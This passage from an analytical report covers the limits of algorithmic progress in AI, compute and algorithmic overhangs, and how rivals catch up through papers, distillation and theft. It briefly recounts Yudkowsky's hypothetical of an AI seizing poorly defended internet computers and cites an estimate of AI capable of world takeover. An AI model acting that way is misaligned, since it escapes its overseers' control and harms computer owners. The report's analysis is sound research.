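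Other theoretical limits concern information. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites a result by Zenil that a language model training on its own output can't improve without bound unless it keeps receiving outside information or gains a way to build symbolic models. This restricts labs less than it might seem to, because their models already learn from outside checks, such as whether a program runs. It would matter more where the checks are slow, as in testing whether a drug works. Ord adds that even an optimal reasoner would have to do experiments and would fail to predict some chaotic systems.

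Practical limits may stop progress much earlier. A program can't use more than 100 per cent of a chip's capacity, so improvements to kernels eventually run out. Scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its training compute, also include a minimum error that no amount of compute removes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates this minimum at 1.9 for the text it used. At that level, predicting the next fragment of text is, on average, as uncertain as picking from about seven equally likely options. But the estimate comes from fitting a curve to small models, and models can also become more useful in ways other than predicting text better.

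Ord lists several other ceilings. Even the best possible neural network may achieve much less with a given amount of compute than some other kind of program could. Training data contain little about certain skills, particularly those people can't put into words. Progress may also stall because of limitations in the AI that started it.

Ceilings of this kind could differ from lab to lab. Two labs that reach the limits of neural networks end up equal, but a lab with poor data could plateau below a rival with better data, and more time would not close the gap.

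### The comparison with human learning

Nobody can derive a limit on how much algorithms can improve, so Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) starts by comparing AI with the human brain, which learns a great deal with little compute.

They take the brain to perform the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so the compute a person uses to become an expert is

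10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, 500 times the estimate for the brain. Estimates of the brain's compute are very rough, so the table also covers figures ten times lower and higher.

| Brain compute, operations a second | Thirty years of learning | Grok 4's training run | A run of 10^28 operations |
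|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10^23 | 5,000 times as much | 100,000 times as much |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 times | 10,000 times |
| 10^16 | 10^25 | 50 times | 1,000 times |

If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, labs would need about four years to close a 50-fold gap and about nine to close a 5,000-fold one.

Forethought uses the last column. The comparison is fair only for a model that can do what a human expert does. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to take over all AI research will need a training run of 10^28 operations, and that each operation will be as useful in that model as in a brain. On those assumptions, the model's training is four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less efficient than human learning. They use a range of two to six to allow for errors in both figures.

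*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), an earlier Forethought note, assumed a training run of 10^29 operations and so put the gap to human efficiency at five orders of magnitude. Oddly, under this method, the more compute a lab needs to build its first automated researcher, the more room it appears to have for better algorithms afterwards. A lab that needed only 10^27 operations would be just three orders of magnitude short of human efficiency, because it would already have found some of the improvements.

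### Allowances beyond human efficiency

Human learning isn't the most efficient learning possible, so Forethought adds allowances for seven ways in which a lab could do better.

| Source of extra efficiency | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| The brain gets too little data for its size | 10- to 100,000-fold |
| People spend little of their time studying what their work requires | 3- to 10-fold or more |
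| The material they study could be much better | 3- to 300-fold |
| Brains have physical constraints that software lacks, such as slow signals | 3- to 100-fold |
| The ablest people learn much better than most, and AI could combine their strengths | 3- to 10-fold |
| Evolution may have missed better ways to learn | 3- to 30-fold |
| Copies of an AI could share what they know without using language | 3- to 10-fold |

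The low figures multiply to about 7,000 and the high ones to about 90 trillion, or roughly 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought the high end was extreme and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered it to 10 orders of magnitude. Adding the two to six orders of magnitude needed to match human learning gives 6 to 16, or about 20 to 53 doublings. In their earlier note, Davidson and colleagues estimated 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

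The first allowance is by far the most important at the high end. It comes from the "Chinchilla" scaling law, under which a language model makes the best use of its training compute when it learns from about 20 fragments of text for each of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A brain has about 10^14 synapses, its closest equivalent to parameters. If it takes in one piece of data a second, it gets only 10^9 in thirty years, or one for every 100,000 synapses. Under the scaling law, a smaller network with more data could do equally well with 10,000 to 100,000 times less compute. But one piece of data a second is a guess, and a second of sight and sound may contain much more information than a fragment of text.

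Multiplying the allowances also risks overstating the total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues tested several improvements to language models separately, the gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. In orders of magnitude, the combined gain was about two-thirds of what multiplication predicts. Forethought's cut from 14 to 10 orders of magnitude is proportionally about the same. Forethought didn't cut its low estimate of 4, which the same correction would reduce to a little under 3.

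Forethought's range describes how much more capable a model could become on the same training compute, expressed as the extra compute that the old methods would need to achieve the same effect. The estimate therefore assumes that capability would keep rising with compute far beyond any scale anyone has tried. The total does not mean that labs could one day train today's models with 10^16 times less compute. That would reduce a run of 10^28 operations to 10^12, which an ordinary laptop can do in about a second. Forethought says the room for cuts of this kind could be much smaller.

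### How the ceiling slows progress

In the growth equation, r stays the same however good algorithms become. Davidson and Houlden instead make it fall by an equal amount with each doubling of software quality, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. After every doubling, the model calculates the time for the next one:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when research labour doubles on fixed hardware. Its median value is 0.3. The r in this equation already accounts for experiment compute being fixed, so progress accelerates whenever r is above 1.

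| r | Length of the next doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.97 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 |
| 0.25 | 1.87 |
| 0.1 | 6.5 |

Progress starts to slow well before algorithms reach the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, the median estimate, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling. With 11 orders of magnitude of room, progress stops accelerating after fewer than two. If r starts at 3.6, the top of the range, progress accelerates for 72 per cent of the way.

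The ceiling also affects where r starts. Davidson and Houlden began with an r of 1.4 from image recognition. They raised it to 4 for the same two reasons as Eth and Davidson, then cut it to 1.7 because a lab on fixed hardware can't keep increasing the number of experiments it runs or look for easy gains at larger scales. They also assumed that software was about ten orders of magnitude from its limits and would move three orders closer by 2030, which lowered r by 0.17 per order, to 1.2. If the limits were only five orders of magnitude away, the same three orders would lower r by about 1.0, to 0.7, and progress would slow from the beginning.

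There is no evidence that r falls in a straight line. Forethought says this assumption could be too pessimistic or too optimistic, and calls the distance to the limits a "massive remaining uncertainty".

### The forecast

The simulation starts when AI has taken over all research at one company. Thirty equally able AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher, so the company has 900 times as much research labour. Surveys and simple models suggested that software progress would then run about 5 to 28 times as fast as before. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

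The simulation drew the initial speed-up, r, p and the distance to the ceiling at random many times, and counted how often software improvements would produce several years' worth of AI progress in a short time.

| Progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

They round the one-year results to 60 and 20 per cent. For comparison, about three years separated OpenAI's GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. They think that fitting 30 years of progress into one year would require either about 30 orders of magnitude of room for better algorithms or a completely new approach to AI.

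These are years of total progress, about half of which had come from software and the rest from compute. To fit three years of progress into one without extra compute, software has to average six times its recent pace, and to fit ten years into one, it has to average twenty times its recent pace.

The 60 per cent result therefore depends more on the initial jump than on the later acceleration. At the median values, software progress starts at eight times its recent pace and, by the equation above, speeds up by only another 10 to 30 per cent before r drops below 1. That eightfold start assumes that labour can replace experiment compute fairly well. With the elasticity from US manufacturing, even unlimited labour could make progress only about 5.7 times as fast, and three years of progress could not happen in one year unless experiments also came to need less compute.

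The forecast also applies only once AI has fully automated research, and it assumes that nobody slows the work down to check that it's safe. It leaves out any growth in compute, which would add to progress. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers.

They did test one obvious omission, the time needed to train each new model. In that version, training time must halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles, which uses up some of the lab's efficiency gains. The results changed by no more than two percentage points. But this version lets training times keep shrinking, whereas Ord expects a minimum cycle time. Some cycles, such as rewriting the program that gives a model its tools, take seconds, but they affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research.

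Ord considers it plausible that an explosion would go through three phases. Growth would first speed up as AI shortens the cycle, then continue at a fast but constant percentage rate once the cycle can't get any shorter, and finally level off near a ceiling. In the middle phase, a leader's growth rate would no longer be rising, even though the leader still had many better algorithms to find.

### Is a human learner the right yardstick?

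The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the brain's compute for the foundation Open Philanthropy, compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to build a bridge, but fewer might do. Likewise, if a person becomes an expert with 10^24 operations, then some method of learning needs no more than that. We can't tell from the brain how much better the best method would be, so any estimate of gains beyond human efficiency depends on the seven allowances.

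Even the room for improvement up to human efficiency is open to dispute, because people don't start from nothing. The discussion of the blog post *no human brains are not much more efficient than computers* is mainly about whether training a model corresponds to a human lifetime or to evolution. A rough estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems since they first appeared is 10^41 operations. A training run of 10^28 operations uses 13 orders of magnitude less, so the comparison with evolution shows no room for improvement.

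But evolution can't have passed on much detailed knowledge. Forethought notes that the human genome holds at most about 10^9 bits, or one for every 100,000 synapses. People probably inherit something closer to a good way of learning, along with some instincts and the brain's basic layout. A lab that discovered an equally good way of learning could use it without repeating evolution. So the objection suggests that such a method could be extremely hard to find, but it does little to show that one is impossible.

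Evolution's contribution may also reduce the allowances for better data. Babies learn how objects move and what other people want without being taught, and better textbooks would not speed this up. Suppose such learning takes just one of the thirty years and can't be shortened. Better material could then cut the total by at most a factor of 30, whereas Forethought's two allowances for more relevant and better-presented material reach 3,000-fold.

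Steven Byrnes raises a different objection in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. He argues that brains and neural networks learn in fundamentally different ways, and sees no reason to expect the same scaling laws to hold for both. If he's right, we can't use the Chinchilla law to judge whether the brain has too little data. Without the allowance for too little data, the other six multiply to between 3 and 9 orders of magnitude, rather than between 4 and 14.

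Byrnes also discusses Ajeya Cotra's objection that if a human lifetime's worth of compute were enough, labs could probably have built transformative AI years ago, since DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaStar had already used about 10^23 operations by 2019. But a lab with enough compute would still need to know the right algorithm. The objection is stronger against the idea that labs will find such an algorithm soon.

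### Easy gains may run out early

Even the low end of Forethought's range, six orders of magnitude, is larger than any past improvement in AI. Forethought mentions that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell a hundredfold in three years, and that Epoch AI found no examples of much bigger gains. A separate estimate put the total improvement in language models between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, a little over four orders of magnitude.

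Much of the past gain from better algorithms may not have been available on fixed hardware. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain at that scale, and they estimated that other improvements in the literature added a further gain of less than tenfold.

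They then compared how models of different sizes improved with compute. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew with scale. It was about eightfold at an easy level of performance and 29-fold at a harder one, and they estimated it at 77-fold at the scale of the largest models of 2017. Overall, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. Measured in doublings, 88 per cent of that gain came from the transformer and the Chinchilla law's better balance between a model's size and its data, both of which are worth more in larger training runs.

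The experiments used small models of at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for large models depend on extrapolating the trend a long way. But if the trend holds, a lab that stopped buying chips would lose a major source of past gains.

Cunningham and colleagues show how severe this could be with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Capability here is training compute (T) multiplied by the quality of the algorithms (A). If T is fixed at 100 and A rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. After that, better algorithms add nothing until the lab has more compute. A rival with the same hardware would catch up in capability as soon as its A reached 100, however far the leader's research had advanced by then.

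Data could impose a similar limit, since better data may explain much of past software progress. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering bad text out of a training set probably helps only once. But they think labs may be able to keep adding tasks for models to practise on, and that AI could help design those tasks.

The results on scale also have a more hopeful reading. Labs expected to have more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best in large training runs and little reason to look for others. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would search for methods suited to that number, and might find many that nobody has looked for. We can't tell from the historical record which reading is right, because compute grew throughout.

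## What would unused compute or unused ideas do to the gap between labs?

Even if progress never compounds, a lab could get ahead in a single jump by finding a way to use an overhang, the term researchers use for a stock of unused compute or ideas. A compute overhang consists of existing chips that could do much more with better algorithms. An algorithmic overhang consists of ideas that would improve AI but that labs haven't yet found or applied.

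### Where the idea came from

In his December 2008 blog post *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that improves itself very slowly on a modest cluster, then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, so that the same program suddenly has far more hardware.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010) concluded in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* that if the software for human-level AI is easy to write, it will arrive while the hardware is barely good enough, and progress will at first be only as fast as chips improve. If the software is hard to write, they concluded, it will arrive when the hardware is much better than necessary, and the change will be abrupt. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also considered the case in which software arrives last, when there is already enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies of the AI.

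A participant in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group discussion of Bostrom's book, questioned whether any spare resources would remain when AI reached human level, since developers should already have used them. An overhang therefore requires both a large stock of resources and a sudden improvement in AI's ability to use them.

*Taboo “compute overhang”* points out that the term has no agreed meaning. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which people could divert large amounts of hardware to powerful AI as soon as the software exists. *Taboo* proposes instead to consider how quickly labs could scale up their largest training runs. The first definition is about running models and the second is about training them, and a lab might be able to expand one without the other.

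According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, modern chess algorithms are worth about a hundredfold increase in compute over older ones, or ten years of hardware progress. Computers running the modern algorithms could therefore have reached a given standard of play about ten years earlier than they did with the older ones. But nobody could have measured this overhang until the better algorithms existed, and the same is probably true of any overhang in AI research.

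### From one cluster to millions of copies

The chips that trained a model can also run it. The number of copies they can run at once is

copies = C / (T · c · s)

where C is the number of operations used in training, T is the training time in seconds, c is the number of operations per token, and s is the number of tokens each copy produces per second. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.)

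Suppose a lab's cluster performs 10^27 operations over three months, or about 1.3 × 10^20 a second. If the model uses a trillion parameters for each token, it needs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token, because each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition. The cluster can then produce about 64 million tokens a second. If each copy of the model produces ten tokens a second, or roughly seven words, the cluster can run about six million copies at once.

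The number is so large because training takes much more compute than generating text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token and generating takes about two, so a cluster can generate about three tokens in the time it took to train on one. A large model is also trained on a substantial part of all the text on the internet.

In practice, the lab would get fewer copies, because chips do less useful arithmetic when they run a model than when they train one. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models this for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. The chips have to read the model's parameters from memory at each step of generating text, and moving the data usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Serving many users together lets them share each read, but a rack of 72 chips needs about 870 simultaneous users before arithmetic becomes the limit. In real tests, chips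 reached about 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory speed.

The amount of text each copy has to read matters even more. Epoch AI estimated that 3.4 million recent Nvidia chips could write 20 billion tokens a second if the model read 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it wrote. If it read 128,000, as an agent on a long task might, output would fall to 500 million tokens a second. A similar fortyfold drop would reduce the six million copies to about 160,000, still far more than any lab's research staff.

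How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, each copy is as good as one of them, and experiment compute stays the same. In Greenblatt's formula, where progress rises with labour to the power of 0.55, 160,000 copies would make software progress about 16 times as fast, and six million would make it about 120 times as fast. With the elasticity from US manufacturing, the speedups would be only about 4 and 5 times, so going from 160,000 copies to six million would add little. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, also doubts that running huge numbers of agents in parallel would bring dramatic gains.

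Labs are also already turning chips into research labour, before AI can do a researcher's whole job. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, valued this use at the prices OpenAI charges customers. If that growth continues, much of the increase in research labour will come before full automation, as the objection in the reading group predicts. The jump in research labour at full automation would then be smaller than a comparison with an all-human staff suggests.

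### Who gains from an overhang

If every lab has a compute overhang, the first to find the missing algorithm gains a temporary advantage. Its rivals already have the chips, so they can make the same jump once they learn the algorithm.

Suppose two labs own identical chips and double their algorithmic efficiency every nine months. One finds a method that makes its research four times as fast. The other learns the method six months later but has to make every later discovery itself. The table shows how many times more efficient the leader's algorithms are than the other lab's.

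| After the jump, each doubling of efficiency takes | 6 months after the discovery | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| As long as the last | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10% less time than the last | 4.9 | 10 | 94 |

In the middle row, each lab jumps only once, and the leader keeps the fourfold advantage it gained while it alone had the method. A larger overhang would increase that advantage. If research became ten times as fast instead of four times, the leader would be 64 times as efficient after six months. In the bottom row, the gap keeps widening even though both labs now have the method. The gap would close in every row if the rival could also copy the later discoveries, so the speed of copying matters as much as the size of the jump.

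The effect of an algorithmic overhang depends on who knows the ideas. If they are public, such as a published method that nobody has tried in a large model, any lab with enough compute can use them. But a discovery may open an area where many more improvements are easy to find. The lab that searches fastest will find most of them first, and it can keep them private. An overhang of compute could therefore help a lab exploit an overhang of ideas, because a lab that has just gained many AI researchers would be especially well placed to search quickly.

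Greenblatt and Mallen suggest that the reasoning models OpenAI developed in 2024 may be a precedent for such a discovery. One reading of Anthropic's benchmark scores suggests that Anthropic made the same gain only in late 2025. If so, this was a one-time jump that a rival matched more than a year later.

A temporary advantage could still have permanent consequences. Greenblatt and Mallen thought that if AI surpasses the top human experts before 2040, there is about a 75 per cent chance that a developer could build AI capable of taking over the world without first using AI to increase chip production more than tenfold. A one-time acceleration might be enough, but the estimate also covers sustained acceleration, existing chip production and a large algorithmic advance. They said they might well revise it. A developer that didn't need to expand chip production would depend less on other companies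 and governments, which might otherwise demand a say in how it used its AI.

### Is there a compute overhang now?

There was a compute overhang before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, according to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Manufacturers made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and could adapt both the chips and the factories to AI. There was also plenty of digital text to train on, and most office work already took place on computers. Since the start of 2022, the world's supply of AI compute has grown a thousandfold.

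By spring 2026, chips were scarce. Rental prices for Nvidia's H100 were rising, although the chip was about four years old and its price would normally have been expected to fall. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the increase in hourly chip prices at about 30 per cent. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, which may have been well above the usual price. Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, although its evidence on demand was indirect.

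These shortages are strong evidence that few chips are idle. They are weaker evidence against an overhang in AI Impacts' sense, because a lab can divert chips that are already in use. If running AI researchers became more valuable than serving customers, a lab could serve fewer customers and outbid other users for chips. The five labs with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, with the rest going to uses such as recommendation systems and smaller models.

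Two labs can't use the same chips, however, so compute that a lab has to rent isn't a shared overhang. The Colossus deal moved chips from one AI developer to another that had more use for them. A lab that found a much better algorithm could rent chips with its new revenue, or with money raised through a demonstration to investors, before its rivals understood why it wanted them. A rival that later learned the algorithm would find less compute available.

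The stock of compute that labs could divert is growing quickly. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Raw arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold over the same period. Li's index grew faster because it also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which agents depend on. On these figures, labs could have run 4.6 times as many copies of a model after a discovery in mid-2026 as after the same discovery a year earlier, even if models had become no more efficient.

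The supply of compute could also overtake demand. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the most capable models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Li and Bye don't know whether there will be enough paid work for them. If there isn't, an ordinary commercial glut would create an overhang, and labs could use the idle agents for research.

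The chip-making capacity not yet used for AI is shrinking. When Greenblatt and Mallen wrote, AI chips took up about 15 per cent of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. Fewer than three doublings of that share would use up the rest, and a lab that wanted many more chips would then have to wait for new factories.

### Would slowing AI down build an overhang?

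An old argument against delaying AI is that hardware keeps improving in the meantime. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as warning that every year without the right algorithm adds to the overhang of unused compute. The first human-level AI would then probably run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed.

By this argument, labs would restart after a pause in AI development with many more chips, and progress would leap ahead. If the capacity to run agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would grow 21-fold during a two-year pause.

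The main reply is that chip purchases would slow down too. Labs pay for compute with revenue and investment, which both depend partly on people expecting better models. If capacity grew only 1.5-fold a year, it would grow 2.25-fold in two years. This reply is persuasive over several years but less so over a few months, because demand for existing models already exceeds supply. Even constant spending would add to the stock of chips for years, and AI chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year.

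A researcher at AI Impacts looked for other technologies in which a pause had led to a jump and found no clear examples, according to PulseAugur's *AI safety researchers debate hardware overhang risk from paused development*, a machine-written summary. That is some evidence against a large effect, but it is limited because few technologies have both depended on one fast-improving input as heavily as AI does and gone through a deliberate pause.

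The effect would also depend on what the pause covered. If governments limited only the size of training runs, labs could still buy chips and test ideas in small models. Unused compute and unused ideas would both build up, and labs could scale up their training runs quickly once the limit ended. If governments also limited chip purchases, much less unused compute would build up, but unused ideas would still accumulate.

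A pause that applied to every lab would give followers time to learn the leader's existing methods, so the labs would restart closer together. But the first lab to make a new discovery afterwards would have more chips to use it on, so its jump would be larger. A lab that had continued its research in secret could make that jump on the day the pause ended.

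## How quickly do rivals get hold of a leader's algorithms?

A rival may learn the leader's method, or it may get only a capability that the method produced. A lab that learns the method can use it in every later model and build on it, while a lab that copies the capability can do what the leader's model does but is no closer to the leader's next discovery. This difference shrinks once models can do AI research, because a lab that has copied a model's research skill can use it to look for methods.

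### Papers, people and open models

When a lab publishes an algorithm, its rivals can learn the method. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), many of the most notable innovations came from labs with a great deal of compute, mainly OpenAI and Google. But a leader can keep a discovery secret by not publishing it. Labs further behind often publish more. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report for a US government commission on China, notes that most Chinese labs release their models' code and weights (parameters), and some of their advances in architecture and training have become industry standards. The leaders can use those advances too, so publication may now help them as much as it helps their rivals.

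Researchers who change employers also take methods with them, including the parts that nobody writes down. Lambert estimates that over 90 per cent of the challenge in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, is getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. If so, a rival that knows only the outline of a method still has most of the work to do, and would benefit greatly from hiring someone who has already done it.

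Researchers can also carry ideas from rivals to the leader, and the richest labs can pay the most. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Nobody has measured how much of a lab's lead a departing researcher takes to a rival. The closest evidence comes from other industries, where one study found that a 10 per cent rise in research spending by firms with similar technology raised a company's own market value by 2 to 3 per cent. Epoch AI doubts that such spillovers could make up for having a tenth of the compute.

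Open-weight releases give rivals a trained model and reveal its architecture, though not necessarily its training data or methods. But the strongest models have been closed, so an open release usually spreads a leader's discovery only after another lab has reproduced it.

### Distillation

In distillation, a lab sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

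Training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers passes on capability without revealing how the stronger one was trained. Epoch AI points out that a lab usually still needs to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to build a model that reasons well across many kinds of task.

Distillation doesn't take much data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly four billion tokens, to transfer much of the ability of its reasoning model R1 to smaller models. On a competition mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 per cent. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a lab needs several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage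 but not remove it.

The accusations grew during 2026. In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of distilling Claude and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba campaign aimed at the reasoning of two Claude models, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a second-hand summary. The same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' AI strategies and said it made development significantly faster and cheaper, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

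It is unclear how much distillation speeds up rivals. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of these disclosures measures what distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in attributing its rivals' progress to copying.

A leader can restrict this route without withdrawing its models. In October, Anthropic said that it had limited access to Claude's reasoning and that distillers were now extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). If distillation accounted for much of Chinese labs' progress, they should now start to fall further behind. In late November, Ahmed reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the gap could reach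 nine months. But US export controls also limit the chips these labs can buy, so a wider gap would not by itself show that distillation had mattered.

### Hints, rediscovery and theft

Epoch AI suggests that an AI breakthrough may lead rivals to repeat it, much as other runners soon ran a mile in under four minutes after Roger Bannister first did so in 1954. Rivals learn from the announcement that it is worth spending money to look for a method, even though they are given neither the method nor the capability.

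One example is AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a program that scored about 80 on a measure of accuracy, fairly close to AlphaFold 2's score of about 90. The team knew the outline of DeepMind's design but not the details of its architecture or training.

Reasoning models are a more recent case. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of them, in September 2024 and the full version in December. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after the preview and one month after the full version. OpenAI had probably finished much of the work well before it announced anything, so the lag from the discovery itself was longer. DeepSeek also seems to have needed far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train and guesses that o1 took about ten times as many.

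R1 may not have been an independent rediscovery. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that DeepSeek had been distilling US models since at least 2024, targeting reasoning among other capabilities, and used the results to train R1. The hint and the distillation may both have helped, but nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much each contributed.

Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. This seems to conflict with nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic got the full benefit of reasoning training only in late 2025. Both could be right, because a lab might get a basic version working in days but need another year before its largest models benefit fully. In that case the method spread almost at once, but OpenAI's advantage from it lasted much longer.

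Labs can also discover the same method independently. They read the same papers and run into the same problems, so this probably happens often. It's hard to observe, because labs that rediscover a method release similar models to labs that copy it.

A rival could steal both a model's capability, by taking its weights, and the method behind it, by taking the code and research notes. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Stolen weights are ready to run, whereas a lab that learns a new method has to train a model with it, which might take three months. Nobody knows how common such thefts are, because successful thieves have good reason to keep quiet. The campaigns that the US agencies describe involved sending questions to models, not stealing their weights.

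### What the measured lags show

Outsiders can't watch methods spread between labs, so they measure how long a follower's models take to match the leader's earlier scores, and the result depends on how they measure this delay.

Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. Kimi was therefore eight and a half months behind if measured from GPT-5, or five months behind if measured from Gemini 3 Pro. The pseudonymous writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth lines through the Chinese and US models' scores and compare those.

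Epoch AI instead took the best open-weight model on each day from January to late May 2026 and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is generous, because an open model passes if it comes out ahead in just 5 per cent of resampled scores. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

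Other estimates use narrower tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks. Eight are private, so developers can't tune their models to those questions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results from Epoch's cybersecurity index and from a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

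| Who is behind whom | Lag | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Open models behind closed, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Open models behind closed | 4–6 months | Nine public benchmarks |
| Open models behind closed | 8–10 months | Eight private benchmarks |
| Open models behind closed, mid-2026 | 4–7 months | AISI's cybersecurity tests |
| Open models behind closed, September 2026 | About 7 months | Furniture assembly |
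| Open models behind closed, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index |
| Chinese models behind US models, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch Capabilities Index |

Open models lag about twice as far behind on private benchmarks as on public ones, which suggests that their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. The private figures are probably closer to the real gap.

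It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. The lag AISI measured in mid-2026 was shorter than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. But the open models it tested had caught up only with closed models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will match those jumps.

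Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3, in July and said it performed about as well as the best US models, including Claude Fable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire called it probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight one. But K3 scored 32.2 per cent in US and British government tests of cyberattack ability, while the top US models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

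Benchmarks can also make a follower look closer to the leader than it is in practical use. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest when R1 came out. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding jobs that customers pay Anthropic for.

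### How much of the lag is about algorithms?

A lab could know all of the leader's methods and still be behind because it has fewer chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI.

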